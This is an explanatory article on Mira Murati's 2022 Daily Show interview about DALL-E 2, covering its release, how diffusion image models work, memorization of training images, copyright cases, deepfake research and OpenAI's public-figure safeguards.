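# Mira Murati's 2022 Daily Show interview on DALL-E and AI

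## The broadcast and the release of DALL-E 2

On 25 October 2022 Mira Murati, the chief technology officer of OpenAI, discussed DALL-E 2 with the comedian Trevor Noah on *The Daily Show*, Comedy Central's satirical news programme. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had opened the system, which makes pictures from written descriptions, to anyone who signed up. Murati said that the system's images are original, that OpenAI had put limits on misuse, that AI of this kind is a tool for extending human ability, and that the public should have a say in how society uses it.

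Murati, an engineer from Albania, had worked on Tesla's Model X before joining OpenAI in 2018, and became its chief technology officer in May 2022. *Meet Mira Murati, the 35-year old CTO of OpenAI*, an early 2023 profile in Analytics India Magazine, mentions the Noah interview as part of her recent turn towards public appearances after years spent mostly out of view.

Rotten Tomatoes lists the episode under 25 October with two guests, Murati and the *Karate Kid* actor Ralph Macchio. According to the programme's podcast notes, Comedy Central's *Trevor Highlights Arizona's Ultra-MAGA Governor Candidate Kari Lake*, Noah also covered the Arizona governor's race that night, and Macchio discussed his memoir, *Waxing On*. Noah had already told a surprised studio audience on Thursday 29 September that he was leaving after seven years, without naming a date, as reported in OPB's *Trevor Noah will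 leave ‘The Daily Show’ after 7 years* (2022). OpenAI had dropped its waitlist for DALL-E 2 on 28 September, the day before Noah's announcement.

John Oliver had already spent ten minutes of *Last Week Tonight* on AI-generated art before Noah's interview, when DALL-E 2 was still invitation-only. Oliver's staff therefore made their pictures with Midjourney, a rival system open to the public, according to USA Art News' *Watch John Oliver Marry a Cabbage Live on TV*. Noah's viewers could sign up for DALL-E 2 the same night they watched the interview.

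### What a text-to-image system does

A text-to-image system takes a written description, called a prompt, and returns a matching picture. OpenAI illustrated its announcements with the system's output and printed some of the prompts underneath. One of them, "Cyberpunk cat, 90s Japan anime style", names a subject and then a drawing style, which is a common form for prompts. DALL-E 2 returned four images for each prompt, as OpenAI explained in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), and users could then ask for variations on a picture or describe a change to it. Such an edit could add or remove an object and adjust the shadows, reflections and textures to suit, according to Jang and Summers in *DALL·E 2, a new AI system that can create realistic images*, the notice for a talk by Joanne Jang, OpenAI's product manager for DALL-E.

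OpenAI's engineers trained DALL-E 2 on a very large collection of captioned images rather than writing rules for what, say, a cat looks like. A training program repeatedly adjusted the model's internal numbers until they captured how the words in captions relate to the shapes, colours and styles in pictures. A prompt then steers the trained model towards an image that fits the words. The prompt can describe a combination that appears in no caption, which is a large part of the appeal.

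DALL-E 2 was the second system called DALL-E, though OpenAI mostly left off the number in its announcements, as did Noah and Murati on the air. The first dates from January 2021. OpenAI's researchers then moved to diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step. In May 2021 they published results in which diffusion models beat generative adversarial networks at producing images like those in ImageNet, a standard research collection. Generative adversarial networks are an older technique in which two networks compete during training. OpenAI published a paper on GLIDE, a diffusion model that works from text, in December 2021, and the DALL-E 2 paper in April 2022.

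### From 200 users to three million

OpenAI used a staged release for DALL-E 2, which it calls iterative deployment, observing how people used the system before admitting more. The first stage was a research preview in April 2022 for 200 artists, researchers and trusted users. On 18 May, Jang (2022) announced in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI would start admitting up to 1,000 people a week from its waitlist, "slowly but steadily", and hoped to speed up as confidence in the safety system grew. Users had made over 3 million images by then. If only 200 people had made them, each would have produced an average of 15,000 in about six weeks, so the preview group had very probably grown from an initial 200.

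On 20 July OpenAI began a beta, with plans to invite one million people over the following weeks. Admitting a full 1,000 people every week since 18 May would have brought in about 9,000, so the July expansion was roughly a hundredfold increase. The beta also turned a research preview into a product. Users got 50 free credits in their first month and 15 each month after that, with one credit paying for one prompt. Another 115 credits cost $15, or about 13 cents a prompt and a little over 3 cents an image. OpenAI also gave users the right to sell the images they made, including those from the preview period.

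OpenAI added outpainting, a feature for continuing a picture past its original edges, in August and removed the waitlist on 28 September. In *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), OpenAI reported that more than 1.5 million users were making over 2 million images a day. In *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022), dated 3 November, it reported more than 3 million users and over 4 million images a day. It also announced that outside developers could now build the system into their own software, as Microsoft was already doing in its Bing search engine and a new design program. The interview came between these two announcements, when DALL·E had somewhere between 1.5 and 3 million users.

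These are OpenAI's own counts. Two million images a day among 1.5 million users is about 1.3 images each. Since each prompt produces four images, the average user entered roughly one prompt every three days. The November figures give the same ratio. A minority of enthusiasts probably made most of the images while many others tried the system only a few times, but OpenAI did not publish a breakdown of use.

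OpenAI said it could go from admitting a thousand people a week to inviting a million because reviewing how people used and misused the system had let it improve its filters, which made wider access possible. That is plausible, but OpenAI also faced competition. Midjourney and several other image generators were open to the public that summer, and OpenAI would have lost users to them if it had kept a million people waiting. OpenAI did not mention competition in any of these announcements, and they don't show how much of the July increase came from better filters and how much from commercial pressure. Murati told Noah that OpenAI had chosen to make DALL-E available within constraints, and it did have a choice, though competition had already limited its options.

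The timeline at the foot of the waitlist announcement on OpenAI's website now puts the preview in March, the thousand-a-week stage in April, the beta in June and outpainting in July, each a month too early. An archived copy of the same post (OpenAI, 2022) has April, May, July and August. The archived months are correct, because they match the dated posts of 18 May and 20 July and the body of the announcement, where OpenAI still writes that it first previewed the system to users in April. Every entry except the latest, September 2022, is now exactly one month earlier than in the archived copy, including those for the research papers of 2021, which looks much more like a formatting fault than a change in OpenAI's account.

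### The conversation and its transcript

Noah first asked how an AI can create an image without copying one, and Murati described how the model is trained on images and their descriptions. After they discussed jobs, Noah turned to outpainting, with Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* as the example. He then asked about safeguards and what would stop someone from faking a picture of a politician. His last question was about the meaning of work, and who people are if they define themselves by their jobs and AI takes those jobs away.

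The fullest text of the interview is in *Look Mom, Generative AI is on Television!*, an issue of Prompt Hunt Newsletter, a daily briefing for AI enthusiasts. The issue reproduces a tweet from 27 October, so it went out at least two days after the broadcast. It offers the transcript to readers who have no time for the video and its "annoyingly human pauses and ums", with the main point of each question and answer in bold. The transcript is roughly a thousand words long, or six to seven minutes of talk at an ordinary speed.

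The tidying was light and a little careless, and it left in several false starts. At one point Murati appears to say "we I don't feel very comfortable" about OpenAI's measures against misinformation, which leaves unclear whether the doubt is the company's or Murati's own. A stray "Right, yeah" in the middle of Noah's question about the Vermeer may well be Murati agreeing, mistakenly included in Noah's lines. The text opens on the first question and stops on Murati's "But I'm optimistic", with no welcome or goodbye, so somebody probably trimmed the ends and possibly the middle too.

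Some passages can be partly checked against a second version, which D'Orsi (2023) quoted in *Alumni News* in May 2023 for the magazine of Dartmouth's engineering school, where Murati had studied. The two texts agree closely in substance. In the newsletter, Murati says of AI that "the society can and should shape it"; the magazine omits "the". Other differences are larger. In the newsletter, Murati names GPT-3, OpenAI's text-writing model, along with DALL-E, and calls them tools that extend "our creativity or our writing abilities". D'Orsi left out both names and the mention of writing. As a result, "them" in "We see them as tools" appears in the magazine to refer to the questions that OpenAI is wrestling with.

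The two versions differ most clearly on a remark about ancient Greece. In the newsletter, Murati says that the Greeks already had the idea of human helpers, and that whoever gives something unlimited knowledge or strength may need to be wary of the vulnerabilities, which places the danger in the helper. In D'Orsi's paraphrase, the helpers are there to balance great powers against vulnerabilities, which makes them closer to a safeguard. The newsletter's reading is better because it keeps the whole sentence and fits what Murati says next, about extending human abilities while staying aware of the weak points.

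The printed transcript is good evidence for the order of topics and the gist of each answer. It is weaker evidence for Murati's exact wording, or for the claim that she didn't say something, because readers can't tell whether a remark was cut or never made. The recording is more reliable in those cases. Comedy Central broadcast the episode and also released it as a podcast.

### The size of the audience

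Few people were watching *The Daily Show* live by the autumn of 2022. *Noah's Arc*, a MediaPost trade column from early October, put the average at about 372,000 viewers an episode, down from 1.3 million when Trevor Noah's predecessor, Jon Stewart, left in 2015. The comedy journalist Sean L. McCarthy (2022), in *What Future Does ‘The Daily Show’ Have After Trevor Noah?*, reported figures for the week Noah announced his departure: 307,000 viewers on Monday and 429,000 on Wednesday, when Hurricane Ian had sent many people to the Weather Channel. The 2022 figures date from about a month before Murati's appearance and include a 40 per cent swing within one week, so they are only a rough guide to the show's live audience at the time, a few hundred thousand people.

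Live viewers were only part of the audience. The programme had 10.1 million subscribers on YouTube, where the clip of Noah's announcement had 866,000 views when McCarthy wrote, within a day of the broadcast. News of a host's departure is an unusual draw, and an interview about software would not necessarily get as many views. Comedy Central later reissued Murati's interview in a podcast compilation on AI, *TDS Time Machine*, and billed her as the "CTO of ChatGPT", although OpenAI did not release that chatbot until five weeks after the interview.

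The newsletter's writers thought the booking itself was the news. They compared it to Bill Gates explaining the internet to David Letterman, and offered a rule of thumb that once late-night television takes something up, it has reached critical mass and is here to stay. DALL-E 2 seems to have reached critical mass before the broadcast, since it already had at least 1.5 million users when Murati appeared, about four times the programme's average live audience. But the broadcast could reach people who had never joined a waitlist for an AI system and were hearing for the first time, from one of the people responsible for DALL-E 2, what it was and whether to worry about it.

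## Whether the images are original

In his first question, Noah said the system does not copy an image or take from something else, but creates one "from nothing". "Exactly," Murati replied, according to the transcript in Prompt Hunt Newsletter. "It's an original image never seen before." She then said that people have always made images, and that OpenAI "took a great deal of these images" and fed them into the system, which learned from them how a description relates to a picture.

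That reply supports only one part of Noah's premise, that the system does not copy. The rest corrects him, since a system that has learned from a great many pictures takes a good deal from them and does not work from nothing. "Exactly" may have been just a polite way to begin. Still, a viewer who heard only the first sentence or two would have come away with Noah's version.

OpenAI also used the word "original" when it introduced the system, promising "original, realistic images and art" on its web page *DALL·E 2*. The word can mean that an image is not a copy of an existing one, that it does not derive from other people's work, or that its maker had the right to use the work it derives from. Murati's claim was about copying, whereas artists who object to image generators mostly complain about derivation and permission.

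### From a caption to a picture

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes DALL-E 2 as a chain of separate models. One of the paper's sample prompts, "a teddy bear on a skateboard in times square", can illustrate the process.

The prompt goes first to CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned images to convert text and pictures into embeddings. An embedding here is a list of 1,024 numbers, and training brings a picture's embedding close to that of its caption. The words about the teddy bear become a text embedding close to the embeddings of pictures they could caption.

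A second model, called the prior, uses the text embedding to produce an image embedding, the list of numbers that CLIP might give to a picture that fits the text. Many different pictures could fit, including day or night scenes and photographs or cartoons. The prior produces an embedding for one of them by starting with random numbers and removing noise step by step. It does this twice, and the system keeps the result that matches the text embedding better. When Ramesh and colleagues skipped the prior in a small version of the system and passed the text embedding directly to the next stage, the pictures got much worse. Their score on FID, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, rose from 7.99 to 16.55.

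The decoder, a diffusion model, then makes the picture. During training, the program mixes an image $x$ with random noise $\varepsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $a_t$ runs from 1 (the clean image) down to 0 (pure noise), and adjusts the model until it predicts the noise well from the mixture. To make a new picture, the decoder starts with pure noise and removes some of it in each of 250 steps, while the image embedding steers the result towards a bear on a skateboard. The picture at this stage is only 64 pixels wide and 64 high. Two further diffusion models enlarge it, to 256 pixels square and then to 1,024. The finished image has 256 times as many pixels as the decoder's, and the enlarging models never receive the prompt. They add fur and neon that fit the small picture. A fresh start from different noise gives a different bear.

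These figures are for the research models. OpenAI gave the public version a modified design and trained it for longer, on a larger collection that it had filtered for quality and safety.

Noah's "from nothing" is accurate only in the narrow sense that the decoder starts with noise that contains no picture, and the system never looks up a stored image. The prior, the decoder and the enlarging models have about 5.5 billion adjustable numbers between them, or 22 for each of the roughly 250 million images in their training data. Even a 64-pixel-square colour image consists of 12,288 values, so the models could store some of the images in those numbers, but nowhere near all of them. Still, everything that turns the noise into a bear comes from training on pictures, about 650 million of them in CLIP's case.

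Murati explains CLIP's role well but leaves out the removal of noise, which is how the system produces an image. Her phrase "understanding the patterns" also gives the system too much credit. CLIP's embeddings don't reliably encode which property belongs to which object, so DALL-E 2 had trouble drawing a red cube on top of a blue one and often misspelled the words on a sign.

### Outpainting *Girl with a Pearl Earring*

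To extend Vermeer's portrait, a user places it on a larger canvas and types a prompt. DALL-E 2 then fills the blank area to match the portrait. This process, called outpainting, is much like inpainting, except that it adds to a picture beyond its original edges instead of filling a gap inside it.

Vermeer painted the girl against a plain dark background, so the painting shows almost nothing of a room around her. Noah described the extension as what there would be "if there was more to this image", which is fair as long as nobody thinks it recovers something Vermeer left out. A second run would produce a different room. "From nothing" is also a poor description of outpainting, because the middle of the finished picture is Vermeer's. Vermeer died in 1675, so users need nobody's permission to extend the portrait, but the same feature works on a picture by a living illustrator.

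When a model extends an image, the new area can contain a copy of a training image. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) blanked out the left half of 100 small images, had diffusion models fill each one in 5,000 times, and kept the ten fillings that scored best on a test for memorization. These fillings were much closer to the missing half when the model had trained on that image. If a user crops a famous painting and asks DALL-E 2 to extend it, the model might therefore reproduce part of the missing area, though the experiment used only small research models.

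### Copies of training images

OpenAI knew before the interview that such models can copy training images. Ramesh and colleagues had already listed "preventing unwanted memorization" among the changes for the public version. In its account of preparing the training data, OpenAI reported that internal predecessors of DALL-E 2 sometimes reproduced training images exactly. Its researchers used 50,000 captions from the training data as prompts, compared each result with the caption's original image, and inspected the closest matches by hand. They found a few hundred true duplicates, less than 1 per cent. Almost all were simple vector graphics, and every one had many near-duplicates in the data. For example, the same drawing of a clock might appear many times, showing different times.

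OpenAI decided to remove the near-duplicates. Comparing every pair in a collection of hundreds of millions of images would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so it sorted the images into clusters of similar ones and compared them only within clusters. This found 85 per cent of the duplicate pairs in a trial, and repeating it with five different clusterings raised the share to 97 per cent. The process removed almost a quarter of the collection. OpenAI had feared that this would make the pictures worse, but human judges slightly preferred those from the model trained on the smaller set. When the researchers repeated the 50,000-prompt search on that model, they found no copies, even after comparing each new image with the entire training set.

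This is good evidence about ordinary use, because a picture's own caption is about the most likely prompt to reproduce it. But finding no copies in 50,000 images is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of up to 6 in 100,000, or up to 120 copies a day at late September's rate of two million images a day. Outsiders could not repeat the test because OpenAI kept the model and its training data private.

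Three months after the interview, Nasr and colleagues searched much harder for copies, using Stable Diffusion, a rival system whose 160 million training images were public. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images and generated 500 pictures for each, 175 million in all. Different starting noise should give different pictures, so they flagged a probable copy when at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical. They confirmed 94 near-copies with a strict pixel-by-pixel criterion and 109 by eye, or about one for every 3,200 captions. Of these, 58 per cent were photographs with a recognizable person as the main subject, which are more troubling to find copied than OpenAI's clock drawings. An explicit copyright notice restricted the use of 35 per cent.

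The same study gives reasons not to rely on removing duplicates alone. Nasr and colleagues got Imagen, a Google system, to reproduce three images that occurred only once in its training data. On a small research model, removing near-duplicates cut the number of copied images only from 1,280 to 986, although they expected the method to work better on large collections. They did not test DALL-E 2, so their study is not evidence for the claim in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) that DALL·E reproduces training data. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an easier way to extract memorized images from Stable Diffusion, without prompts, captions or access to the training data.

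Murati's "never seen before" was therefore very probably true of nearly everything DALL-E 2 made. Her statement would have been more accurate, and no less flattering to OpenAI, if she had added that earlier versions had copied training images and that the company had removed almost a quarter of its training data to stop this.

### Why a diffusion model makes anything new

It is not obvious why these models produce new pictures at all. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from the fact that a diffusion model that met its training goal perfectly could only return training images. At each step, such a model would move the noisy picture $x_t$ in the direction

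$$s(x_t) = \frac{1}{1-a_t}\sum_i W_i(x_t)\,\bigl(\sqrt{a_t}\,x_i - x_t\bigr),$$

where the $x_i$ are the training images and $W_i(x_t)$ is the probability that $x_t$ is a noisy version of $x_i$. Every training image pulls the picture towards itself in proportion to that probability. The closer the picture comes to one of them, the stronger that image's pull, until the others hardly count and the process ends in a copy. New pictures depend on the model falling short of its goal.

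In Kamb and Ganguli's theory, image models depart from their training images in a systematic way. Convolutional networks, a common type in image models, process each small neighbourhood of a picture separately and apply the same rule everywhere. Each patch of the new picture can therefore come to resemble a patch of a different training image, and the result is a mosaic that is new as a whole but made of pieces drawn from the training images. Kamb and Ganguli used this theory to predict the outputs of small networks picture by picture, with a median agreement ($r^2$) of about 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. The theory also explains the extra limbs for which image generators became notorious, since distant patches form independently.

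OpenAI wanted DALL-E 2 to do more than "stitch together" existing images. The theory only partly fits DALL-E 2, because its decoder has attention layers, which connect distant parts of a picture. For small networks with such layers, the agreement fell to about 0.77. The two models that enlarge the image lack these layers, so the fine texture of a DALL-E 2 image may be closer to a mosaic than its composition is, but Kamb and Ganguli did not test any models of that size.

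Bonnaire and colleagues studied how the length of training affects copying. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small grey photographs of faces. The networks began making good new faces after about 100,000 training steps, however many photographs they were trained on, but began copying only after roughly 300 steps per photograph. A model trained on 1,000 photographs therefore makes good pictures without copying between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps. With 10,000 photographs, that period extends to about three million steps.

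These numbers do not apply to DALL-E 2, whose decoder is almost a thousand times larger, and larger networks started copying sooner in the experiments. But the pattern helps explain why a typical picture in a huge collection is not copied. That explanation does not cover heavily duplicated pictures. By Ramesh and colleagues' figures, training used each image six or seven times on average, so a drawing with a hundred near-duplicates was in effect used more than 600 times.

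### Artists' consent and copyright

By Murati's own account, the images derive from other people's work. A familiar defence is that painters learn from paintings too. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the images are derivative, because hardly any art would count as original if learning from earlier work ruled it out. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint about permission, because a developer, unlike a student in a museum, copies image files in bulk to build a commercial product.

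Murati's wording in the printed transcript blurs the distinction between the people who made the images and OpenAI, which took them. In a single sentence, she uses "we" first for humanity, which has been making images "since the beginning of time," and then for OpenAI. The transcript contains nothing about whose pictures these were or whether their makers had agreed. OpenAI described them as captioned images from the internet, and it had acknowledged that exact copies could raise questions of copyright, ownership and privacy.

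In January 2023, artists filed the first copyright class action against image-generation companies. The defendants are Stability AI (the company behind Stable Diffusion), Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, but not OpenAI. Much depends on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, especially where the new use is "transformative", meaning it serves a different purpose from the original. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a group that represents rights holders, argued in a brief against OpenAI in a separate case that AI training is not transformative. It added that a market for training licences already exists, so developers who take works without paying do measurable harm.

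The developers reply that training is fair use and that their systems take only what copyright does not protect. Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt made both arguments in October 2026 against EVOX, which is suing over some 104,000 car photographs, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). They said the outputs copy only a photographic "look". That argument is weaker where a system produces a recognizable character. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in 2025 over pictures of figures such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader, and Warner Bros. later sued too. According to Sizov's *Midjourney* (2026), the company also claims fair use and wants the studios to disclose their own use of AI, hoping to show that training on unlicensed work is normal in the industry. The studios' lawyer called this request a fishing expedition.

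The main American cases on image generators remain undecided. In the artists' suit, the judge has set the hearing on summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, for 29 September 2027 (PayAuthors, *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing*, 2026). The studios' case is still at the evidence stage. A September 2026 order requires Midjourney to give its training images and videos to the studios' lawyers (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image*, 2026). That would give the lawyers the kind of access that outside researchers never had to DALL-E 2's data.

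An appeals court did rule against an AI developer that month, upholding a finding that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal research service on Westlaw material, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). But the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes, so the ruling settles little for image generators.

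The photo agency Getty Images failed to persuade Britain's High Court in 2025 that Stability AI had infringed its copyright, and has taken the question to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. But the High Court did hold Stability AI liable for trademark infringement in the images its system produced, Mills (2026) reports in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*.

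An image can also look entirely new and still not qualify for copyright. The US Copyright Office refuses to register purely AI-generated works, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to that position, Mills adds. OpenAI had given DALL-E 2 users the right to sell their pictures, but a user who had only typed a prompt might be unable to stop someone else from selling the same picture.

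## Misuse, deepfakes and safeguards

Noah's question about safeguards, as Prompt Hunt Newsletter printed it, raises two worries. Someone could type in that "a politician was caught doing something" and get a convincing picture of it. Politicians could then dismiss real pictures of themselves as the work of "that fake program". In 2019, legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of such a denial.

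Murati's answer, as printed, is entirely about fake pictures. OpenAI can do something about these, at least when they come from its own system. It can do much less to stop a politician from dismissing a real photograph as fake, because the politician only needs the public to know that image generators exist.

### Fake scandals and false denials

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested fake political scandals about sex, corruption or prejudice on 2,085 people. The fake videos substantially hurt the politicians' reputations, while text-only fakes did not, and journalists' fact checks reduced the harm. In a study described by PsyPost, deepfakes lowered opinions of politicians even among people who realized they were fake, although the effect mostly faded within a week.

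Research on the liar's dividend is more mixed. For *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read about or watched a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, the politician then either gave no response or falsely claimed the story was misinformation. In one version of the claim, the politician stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and in the other, the politician blamed political opponents.

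When the story was written, politicians gained support both by falsely appealing to uncertainty and by falsely blaming opponents. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of participants who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who saw a false claim. Across the four experiments, appealing to uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. People from the other party also became less hostile. When the story was on video, three of four comparisons showed no reliable gain. In the fourth, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. That experiment took place in November 2022, just after the midterm elections and within weeks of Murati's interview. By then, 8 per cent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22 per cent in February 2021, but the later sample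 also came from a different survey platform.

None of these experiments used a still photograph, which is what Noah was asking about. They also only weakly support the idea that false claims of misinformation work because of AI. The claims worked best against written stories, which anyone could invent long before image generators existed. In a separate experiment with 2,996 people, claiming misinformation worked better than apologising by 0.10 standard deviations, but better than a plain denial by only 0.06, a difference small enough to be chance. It is also unclear how many people believed the claims. In the last experiment, the share who thought the politician had made the remark fell from 44 per cent to about 35, but there was no such drop in earlier experiments, which used a vaguer question.

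A newer experiment did find a liar's dividend for video. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 German-speaking participants, mostly students, real footage of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech, and an allegation that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read a made-up statement in which the politician either apologized or called the video a deepfake. On a seven-point scale, they rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, and at 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

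That is a large gap, but an apology admits the offence, and the experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent. The gap therefore combines any benefit from the lie with any harm from the apology. Grohmann and colleagues' analysis supports this reading, since only about a sixth of the advantage (0.20 of 1.22 points) came through a stronger belief that the video was fake.

Real cases are harder to measure. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) examines one from Sudan, where the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed in July 2023 that AI had produced a leaked recording of him. The recording was authentic. Of 105 popular replies to his post, 91.4 per cent distrusted the claim and 1.9 per cent accepted it. Many argued that the AI of the time could not have produced the overlapping voices and local jargon, but this argument gets weaker as the technology improves. Popular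 replies are also a poor sample of public opinion, and many of these came from people who already disliked Ardol.

### Murati's answer and OpenAI's documents

Murati told Noah that OpenAI had released DALL-E with constraints because it wanted people to understand what AI can do. Although anyone could already use the product, she then admitted, in a sentence garbled in the transcript, that she did not feel "very comfortable around the mitigations on misinformation". Her next sentence begins "And so we do have some guardrails", which suggests that she was citing this discomfort as the reason for strict limits.

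Murati gave the ban on public figures as her example. She said OpenAI removes certain data before training, so the system "can't create a politician for you". After training, filters on prompts block violence and hate.

The data filters that OpenAI described in 2022 targeted only graphic violence and sexual content. Its researchers collected a few hundred examples of each category, trained classifiers to recognize them, and improved the classifiers by having people label difficult images. They set the filters to catch nearly all violent or sexual images, even if that meant many false alarms, because they reasoned that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5 per cent of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

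The filters unexpectedly worsened gender bias. When OpenAI tested them on its earlier model GLIDE, the prompt "a ceo" produced almost only men, a higher share than before filtering. The filters had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14 per cent but "man" by only 6 per cent, probably because the collection showed women in sexualized contexts more often and perhaps because the classifiers were biased.

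OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half the cats but three quarters of the dogs. That leaves two cats for every dog, and counting each dog twice restores the balance. For real images, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and used the weight

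$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}.$$

An image that the classifier rated 80 per cent likely to be from the unfiltered collection therefore counted four times. After the correction, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1 per cent of their original values.

OpenAI's account of its training data does not mention removing public figures. During the research preview, OpenAI reported that it was rejecting "attempts to create the likeness of public figures", which sounds like a check on requests. Its DALL-E 2 page refers to unexplained "advanced techniques" for preventing photorealistic faces of real people. Those techniques could have included removing data, so the documents neither confirm nor refute Murati's account. Alternatively, she may have confused removing violent and sexual images from the training data with blocking requests for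 images of politicians.

Viewers could rely more on her assurance if the model had never learned politicians' faces, because it then could not draw good likenesses of them. If it had learned the faces, preventing such images would depend on filters catching each request.

Murati's description of the prompt filters matches OpenAI's documents. But the printed transcript doesn't include the rule closest to Noah's question. According to Michigan Public's *Surreal or too real?*, an NPR report from July 2022, OpenAI also banned pictures of ballot boxes and protests, and any image that "may be used to influence the political process or to campaign".

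The transcript also doesn't mention that OpenAI had relaxed a rule about faces five weeks before the broadcast. DALL-E 2 had rejected uploaded pictures with realistic faces, partly to prevent deepfakes, but in September 2022 OpenAI began letting users upload and edit them (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces*, 2022). OpenAI said it had better ways of detecting and responding to misuse, and that users had asked for the change, including a reconstructive surgeon who wanted to show patients likely results. These are good reasons, but a viewer who heard only that DALL-E could not create an image of a politician would not have guessed that it now accepted photographs of real people.

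Noah also asked whether OpenAI could prevent such fakes completely. It could not, if only because it did not control the other image generators. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, told KQED that DALL-E's safeguards were "not perfect", but that Stable Diffusion had come out soon afterwards with "zero guardrails" and open code. Farid's team had a copy running in about an hour.

### What the violation rate can show

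OpenAI published early figures on misuse in May 2022. Jang reported that less than 0.05 per cent of the images users had downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible violations. Human reviewers confirmed about 30 per cent of those, or fewer than 15 per 100,000 images downloaded or shared, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible.

The figures suggest that detected abuse was rare in the preview and most flags were false alarms. They exclude violations that OpenAI missed, and a picture that broke no rule could still mislead people under a false caption. The preview users were also a selected group, and OpenAI had asked them not to share photorealistic pictures with faces, so the count mostly left out the images most relevant to Noah's question.

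Even with this very low rate, two million images a day could have meant up to 300 confirmed violations daily if the public had kept every image and broken the rules only as often as the preview users.

A year after the interview, OpenAI reported no evidence of large-scale misuse of DALL-E 2 for misinformation. This is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI might have missed such misuse, because it was still developing ways to recognize its newer system's images once they had left its site.

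### The public-figure rule after 2022

OpenAI published much better evidence about its public-figure rule for DALL-E 3, the successor to DALL-E 2. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that an early version could "reliably generate" public figures, and sometimes did so without being asked for them by name. About 3,500 images from an early trial contained a public figure. If OpenAI had removed politicians from DALL-E 2's training data, it evidently did not rely on the same method for DALL-E 3.

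OpenAI added several checks around DALL-E 3. ChatGPT, which passed users' requests to the model, refused some of them and rewrote others, for example by changing "Lebron James" to "a professional basketball player". OpenAI also extended its list of blocked names and added a classifier to catch public figures in finished images. It then tested the system on 500 artificial prompts requesting public figures. The early version, which already had some safeguards, had produced public figures in 2.5 per cent of its images, and the release version produced none. On 500 harder prompts drawn from the trial, the release version still produced them about 0.7 per cent of the time. These were OpenAI's own tests, but they gave an estimate of how often the safeguards failed, which Murati's answer did not.

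Murati sounded more cautious about Sora, OpenAI's video generator, in March 2024. She told the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI would not release anything it did not "feel confident on" regarding global elections, Fortune reported. She gave these doubts as a reason to wait, though she had expressed similar ones in 2022 about a system that was already public. Waiting was also easier with Sora because it was still much more expensive to run than DALL-E.

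In March 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator built into its GPT-4o model and dropped the general ban that Murati had described to Noah. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) described the generator as significantly more capable than DALL-E 3 and able to make photorealistic images. The software developer Simon Willison highlighted a passage in the same document: "we are not blocking the capability to generate adult public figures".

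Joanne Jang, who had explained DALL-E 2's restrictions in 2022, now defended the looser policy. She wrote that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*. According to a longer extract in BGR, OpenAI let anyone the model could depict join an opt-out list because it did not want to decide who was "important enough" for protection.

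Jang had a point, since a blanket ban also blocks satire and harmless pictures of public figures. But an opt-out list leaves it to the people depicted to learn that the list exists and ask to be on it, and it does nothing about fakes made before they ask.

OpenAI still restricted what users could do with a person's likeness. As of August 2025, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* said that the image generator could often depict public figures from a text prompt. It prohibited users from editing pictures of real people without their explicit consent, and from making images to impersonate, harass or defraud. A fake image of a politician taking a bribe might well break these rules. But a rule against harmful use is harder to enforce than a ban on all pictures of politicians, because OpenAI has to judge what each picture is for.

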